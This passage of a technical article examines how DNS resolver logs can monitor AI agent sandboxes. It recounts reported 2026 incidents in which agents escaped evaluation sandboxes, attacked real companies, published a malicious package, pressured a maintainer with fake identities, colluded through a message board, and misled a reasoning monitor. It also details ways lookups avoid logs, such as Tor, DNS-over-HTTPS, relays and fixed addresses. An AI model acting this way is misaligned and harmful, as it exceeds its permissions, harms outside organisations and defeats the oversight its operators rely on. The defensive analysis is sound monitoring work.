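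That log may not exist, since Kubernetes' *Debugging DNS Resolution* presents logging as something to add to the CoreDNS configuration when looking for faults. The CoreDNS page *log* warns that logging slows down busy servers. A default entry includes the client's address and port, the name and type queried, the response code and the response size, but not the answer. The sample entry also has no timestamp, so an operator would need the one that the log collector adds.

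An entry can also include the pod's name, its namespace (a named section of the cluster) and its labels (tags an operator chooses). According to CoreDNS's *kubernetes*, CoreDNS must run in a mode that tracks every pod, which takes substantially more memory, and the query must arrive from the pod's own address. The sample configuration in the Kubernetes guide uses a different mode, so an operator who copied it would get only addresses.

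NodeLocal DNSCache, a common way to speed up lookups in Kubernetes, breaks the second condition. It runs a DNS cache on each node, the machine that hosts the pods. Pods query that cache, and CoreDNS receives only the queries the cache can't answer, which arrive from the cache's address. In Google's version, the cache forwards queries to different servers depending on the name and the cluster's DNS provider (Google Cloud, *Set up NodeLocal DNSCache*), so queries for some names may bypass the cluster's DNS server. The operator would then have to collect the log on each node.

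Kubernetes can also turn one lookup into many log entries. The guide's sample settings list five suffixes for short names, such as svc.cluster.local, and make the stub resolver try them first for any name with fewer than five dots. Because packages.example.com has only two, a typical Linux program would look up packages.example.com.svc.cluster.local and four similar names before the real one. If it requests both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, CoreDNS may log 12 queries, of which ten return NXDOMAIN. An investigator searching for names that a model made up would have to remove these NXDOMAIN entries first.

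An operator can combine the two logs, since CoreDNS records which pod made the query and the cloud's log records the answer. But matching entries may be minutes apart. Suppose the AWS resolver logs an answer with a TTL of 300 seconds at 14:01, and a second pod looks up the same name at 14:05. CoreDNS logs the second query but, with the guide's 30-second cache limit, no longer has the answer, so it forwards the query to the AWS resolver. The resolver answers from its cache and logs nothing, so the answer the second pod received is in the AWS entry from four minutes earlier.

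### Sandboxes that handle DNS themselves

Some sandboxes for AI-written code control DNS directly. One of them, microsandbox, runs code in small virtual machines and intercepts their DNS queries on the host machine (microsandbox, *DNS*).

1. A program in the sandbox sends a query.
2. The host compares the name with the operator's rules before forwarding anything.
3. If the rules deny the name, the host returns NXDOMAIN itself.
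4. If they allow it, the host forwards the query to a resolver, notes which addresses come back, and passes on the answer.

In step 3, the query never reaches the outside resolver, so that resolver's log contains the names the agent was allowed to look up but none of the names it was refused. The refused names may be the more interesting ones, and a record of them has to come from the host.

By default, the host uses the same resolvers as the machine it runs on, but the operator can choose others. A program can also send a query to a specific outside resolver, and microsandbox will deliver it if the rules allow that resolver's address. An operator who wants a complete enterprise log should therefore permit DNS only to the sandbox's own gateway.

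microsandbox can read DoT only if the operator has it decrypt TLS, and it refuses DoQ, after which programs normally fall back to plain DNS. It can't tell DoH from other web traffic. It does check the unencrypted host name at the start of a TLS connection against its list of blocked domains, which catches some programs that use a fixed address. Rules that allow a domain work only after the same sandbox has looked it up, much like the Windows feature that opens the firewall after a lookup.

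Codex runs commands on a developer's own computer without network access by default. If the user turns on access, commands can connect anywhere unless the user also turns on Codex's local proxy, which checks each requested host against a list of allowed domains. These rules also apply to any scripts and other programs that a command starts.

The Codex proxy looks up a name before allowing it, and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns a private address. This reduces the risk of DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's DNS server gives a harmless address for the check and a private one when the program connects. OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" because the connection can go to a different address from the one checked. The resolver's log may therefore contain two different answers for one request, and an investigator who matches the first with the flow log may be using the wrong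 one.

These lookups come from the developer's computer, so they may be hard to separate from the developer's own. The proxy can produce a better record. OpenAI documents an event for each decision the proxy makes about a host, with a timestamp in milliseconds and, optionally, the conversation ID. The ID connects a host name to one agent session without matching addresses. But the proxy is part of the agent's own software, and the operator has to turn on event export, so the resolver's log is still useful as an independent check.

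### One resolver identity per session

A resolver log can also contain a session identifier if the operator gives each sandbox a unique value that the resolver records. Operators usually use the client address, but this fails if a forwarder or shared gateway replaces the address before the query reaches the resolver.

Another way to identify the sandbox behind a lookup is to give each sandbox its own resolver address. A single DNS server can accept queries at many addresses, so the operator could configure one sandbox to use 10.0.0.101 and the next to use 10.0.0.102. dnstap entries can hold both the client's and the server's addresses, and CoreDNS can include the server's address in its log. Even if a gateway has replaced the client's address, the server's address still identifies the sandbox. A firewall rule should limit each sandbox to its assigned resolver address, because otherwise one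 agent could make lookups that appear to be another's.

A third way uses credentials. Each entry in the sample log in AWS's *Gain visibility into DNS activity with Route 53 Global Resolver* includes a token ID, a token name and an expiry time. AWS built this resolver for client devices, and its sample token has the name "device-123456". An operator could instead create a token for each agent session and give it the session's name:

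1. At 14:00 the operator's software starts session 7f3a and creates a token called session-7f3a.
2. It configures the sandbox's stub resolver to present that token with its queries.
3. The resolver logs each query with the token's name, whatever address the query came from.
4. At 14:40 the session ends, and the software revokes the token.

An investigator can then find the session's lookups by searching for one name, even if another sandbox took over the address at 14:41. The sample log also includes a refused query, with the token and the requested name but no answer, so such a log would cover failed attempts too.

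A session identity doesn't show which program in the sandbox made the lookup, because the agent's browser and installer would share it. An agent that can read the token might also pass it to another machine. Keeping the token in a forwarder outside the sandbox would prevent this, as long as the forwarder serves only that sandbox or uses a different token for each sandbox.

### A lookup is also egress

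A DNS lookup can leak information even if the sandbox can't open any other connection, because the queried name can carry data to whoever controls the domain. Names are limited to 255 bytes, so one query carries little data, but a program can send thousands of queries.

In 2026, security researchers disclosed that some AI code sandboxes with restricted internet access still let data leave through DNS. Blocking connections therefore doesn't stop all outbound traffic if a general-purpose resolver is still available. For this reason, microsandbox's rules treat each DNS query as outbound traffic. If an operator allows only certain IP addresses, microsandbox refuses all lookups, because a query has no destination address yet for those rules to match.

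Refusing lookups of unapproved names before they go out is the strongest protection, and it suits agents that need only a few hosts. Encrypting the query doesn't help, because the resolver still forwards the name. Rose and colleagues point out that encryption can even benefit an attacker.

If an agent needs to look up names without restriction, the operator can watch for the warning signs in the NIST guide, such as unusually many queries or random-looking names. Microsoft also recommends monitoring query patterns.

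A high number of queries from an agent isn't necessarily suspicious, because a large installation can cause a burst of lookups and Kubernetes suffixes can multiply them. Comparing a session with earlier sessions that did similar work makes more sense than comparing it with an office computer. Random-looking names can also be harmless, since content delivery networks use them. Many different names under one unfamiliar domain, each used once, would be a stronger sign of suspicious activity than any single odd name.

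Resolver logs are well suited to finding leaks in which a program sends data out inside the names it looks up. Each new piece of data needs a new name, which no cache will have, so the queries should appear even in a log that omits cached answers. The program may have encoded the data first, however.

### Is DNS the cheapest place to watch agents?

Infoblox, which sells DNS management and security products, argues that each agent starts by looking up a name, and that this lookup is "the cheapest place" to see and manage where the agent connects. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Two of the NIST guide's three authors, Liu and Gibson, work there, so the guide's support for DNS as a security control isn't entirely independent evidence.

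The claim about cost is still plausible for a company that runs many kinds of agents without a common proxy. It can turn on logging for a whole cloud network with a few settings, without changing any agent. Google makes no separate charge for its DNS logs beyond the cost of storing them. Decrypting and storing the agents' web traffic would cost far more. But Infoblox's argument leaves out the work of finding out which session made a lookup, which may cost more than the storage, especially in a cluster where addresses change every few minutes. (Infoblox does sell software to keep track of those addresses.)

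If a company already sends its agents' traffic through a proxy, the proxy's log is a better source than DNS logs. Adding the host name to it takes little work, and each entry describes a request the agent actually made. DNS logs are then useful mainly for detecting traffic that bypassed the proxy.

A program can bypass DNS by connecting to a fixed IP address, and a resolver records a query, which the program may never follow with a connection. Infoblox therefore overstates its case when it describes DNS as the layer that AI "cannot avoid using" and as a place to record that a system reached its destination. When tools run at the model's provider, the customer's resolver has almost nothing to log.

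## What resolver logs could have shown in the agent incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken hostile action against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's agents used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, AISI's used one that the institute had opened on purpose, and OpenAI's went through an internal package service. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't mention resolver logs in their main accounts of the incidents, so what those logs would have contained can only be inferred.

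### Anthropic: access that nobody knew about

Anthropic was testing its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left access open without either company's knowledge.

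Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports finding it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

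The investigators therefore searched the agents' transcripts for evidence that a machine had been online. A resolver log would probably have been quicker to check, at least for connections that began with a DNS lookup.

In one of the exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's domain, so the log would have needed to include answers to distinguish the two. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

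Suppose the fictional target was target.example.com, and the simulation gave it the private address 10.30.0.8. A log that recorded only queries would show the name the model had been told to attack, which would look normal. If the log also recorded answers, an entry with the public address 203.0.113.25 would show that the resolver had returned the address of a real host instead.

In a sandbox that is supposed to be sealed, the resolver should not answer a query for a public name with a public address, unless the name belongs to something the sandbox needs, such as the model's API. An operator could set an alarm for any answer that breaks this rule. The alarm would need no list of suspicious sites, and it should almost never go off in a properly sealed sandbox.

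Such an alarm would probably have exposed the open connection months earlier, in January for the oldest incident (about seven months before Anthropic found it) and in April for the earliest of the other three. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a prompt alert could have let someone stop a run well before it finished.

This assumes that the sandbox's lookups went to a logged resolver. Anthropic doesn't identify the resolver, which could have belonged to Irregular or to a cloud provider. Somebody would also have had to set up the alarm, and people who believe a sandbox is sealed have little reason to watch it for internet traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular "could have reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly". This suggests that some network logs existed, but it doesn't show whether they covered DNS.

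The alarm could also go off when a firewall blocked every connection, but the operator would still want to know that lookups were getting out.

In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open an account there, it first looked for a phone number service and then an email provider. The resolver log would probably have contained a series of domain names that should not appear in a sealed exercise. It might also have shown that the model was publishing a package rather than installing one, because Python's standard upload tool uses a separate host name, upload.pypi.org. It would not have contained the package or identified the 15 outside systems that downloaded and ran it.

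The resolver log would probably have been less complete for the third July incident, in which an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model scanned names or addresses. A scan of addresses could have left many entries in a flow log but almost none in the resolver log, as with the port scanner that Hageman and colleagues tested.

Anthropic's later tests of its monitors provide the best argument for the log in this case. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that the internet around it was simulated. A rule that checks whether a DNS answer is public or private doesn't use the model's reasoning, so such claims can't suppress its alerts.

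Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, though it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify that a sandbox is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor network activity throughout. The isolation check could include looking up a public domain name. A public address in the response would reveal a problem, but a failed lookup wouldn't prove that the sandbox was sealed, because a program might still connect directly to an IP address.

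### AISI: access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers activity between 25 and 28 July. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and used fake identities to press the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

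On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, the anonymity network. According to the report, the agent's use of Tor in its dealings with GitHub set off the alert. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then checked the transcripts with automated scans and expert reading.

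Tor passes traffic through several relays run by volunteers. A program normally gives Tor the name of the host it wants, and the last relay looks up the address. AISI's own resolver would therefore probably have had no entry for hosts the agent reached this way. It might not have had an entry for Tor either, since the Tor software comes with the addresses of some servers to start from. If the agent downloaded that software during the run, a lookup of the download site may have been the only trace in the resolver's log.

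A flow log would have been more useful here because it would have recorded the connections to Tor relays and the amount of data sent. An investigator could compare the addresses in it with the list of relay addresses that the Tor Project publishes. Even without that list, the connections would have stood out because they had no matching DNS lookup.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Willison (2026), who quotes the institute's technical report, was surprised that these agents ran without any network sandboxing, though AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The alarm that suits a sealed sandbox would have gone off constantly on the agents' direct traffic, because looking up public names and getting public answers was a normal part of the test.

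An investigator would also have learned very little from a lookup of github.com, because an agent could make the same lookup to download a tool, submit malicious code or leave messages for other agents. At least one of AISI's agents left such messages on GitHub.

Comparing DNS lookups across the 122 runs might have shown which runs to investigate. Each run used one of two simulated networks, so their ordinary lookups should have overlapped a good deal. If github.com appeared in a hundred runs and a file-transfer service in only one, that run would deserve a closer look. The agent in the most serious case did send files to real people through such a service. But agents that search the web freely also visit many harmless sites that appear in no other run, so this method would probably have produced many false leads.

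A resolver log might still have given AISI a chance to notice the activity earlier. The activity began three days before the alert, and Willison reproduces a timeline of the attempt on the GitHub project that covers 34.5 hours. AISI concedes that its general monitoring found the traffic only afterwards, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: access through another service

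OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from Artifactory, which OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited vulnerabilities in Artifactory and used it to reach outside hosts. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks. In the main incident, outside access began on 8 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

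Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security data. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual API calls inside its own research systems. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored externally and contacted Hugging Face.

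Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory service had appeared in its investigation. The name helped the companies establish that they were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of record the name came from, so this can't be counted as a success for DNS logging.

The investigators had unusually rich records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered the agent's logs from an outside sandbox that the agent had taken over, and matched them with its own platform's logs. OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning and outputs, and gave outside researchers access to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent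 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises.

A resolver log at OpenAI would probably have been poor evidence of which agent did what. A sandbox only had to look up Artifactory's name, as it would for an ordinary package installation. Artifactory then made the outside request, so any lookup of the outside host would appear under Artifactory's address, much as with a proxy that resolves names for its clients. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their outside lookups through Artifactory would all have appeared under that same address.

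Artifactory's own request log might not have made them easy to tell apart either. Until early July, many of the sandboxes shared one credential for the service, so an investigator would have needed some other detail, such as the sandbox's address, to identify the agent.

The same log could have been quite good at detecting that something was wrong. A package service normally contacts a limited set of registries. On 8 July, after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the first outside site that agents reached was issues.chromium.org, a public bug tracker. If Artifactory looked up that name, the entry would have been unusual enough to justify an alert three days before the compromise of Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first use of Artifactory as a relay to 26 May, so a log from that period might have contained an earlier warning.

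An earlier warning might not have changed the outcome, though. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool reported port scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July after finding that agents had gained administrator access, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI had not understood at the time how serious these warnings were, and it might have misjudged a DNS alert too.

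Once the agents were working from the outside sandbox, OpenAI's resolver would have recorded even less, because programs there would have used that sandbox's resolver, which belonged to neither company. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents began looking up Hugging Face's database servers through a DNS-over-HTTPS relay on 12 July, so those lookups probably bypassed the usual logs too. Willison (2026) reports in another post that the agent also altered name resolution during the intrusion, so even a resolver log at Hugging Face could have been incomplete.

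Hugging Face's resolver might have recorded other lookups from its compromised machines, but some would have looked ordinary. The agents exchanged commands and results with those machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so the host name was one that the company's machines had good reason to look up.

### Direct and relayed access compared

The table compares what each test's operator could probably have learned from the resolver log. The first column lists access routes. The entries in the later columns are inferences based on two assumptions, that the log included answers as well as queries and that the sandboxes used the logged resolver.

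| Case and route | Source address on outside lookups | Best available warning sign | Could the log identify the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, direct access by mistake | The sandbox's | Any unexpected public answer | Yes, with a record of which run had which address |
| AISI, direct access on purpose | The sandbox's | A name that few other runs looked up | Yes, with the same record |
| AISI, access through Tor | None in AISI's log | Connections with no matching lookup, from a flow log | Not from lookups |
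| OpenAI, access through Artifactory | Artifactory's | A name that a package service doesn't normally need | No, only the shared service |

A resolver log works well when an agent connects directly, because the lookups come from the machine where the agent is working. The log would have been most useful in Anthropic's case, where the resolver should have returned almost no public addresses. For AISI's direct traffic, the log could have linked domain names to runs equally well, but someone would have had to judge which names were suspicious.

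When agents connect through a relay, the relay's log is a better record than the resolver's, as with a company's proxy, provided that each sandbox has its own credential and the relay is trustworthy. In OpenAI's case, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, so investigators would also have needed a copy of its logs on a machine the agents couldn't reach. With Tor, the operator doesn't run the relays and has to decide whether to allow the connection at all.
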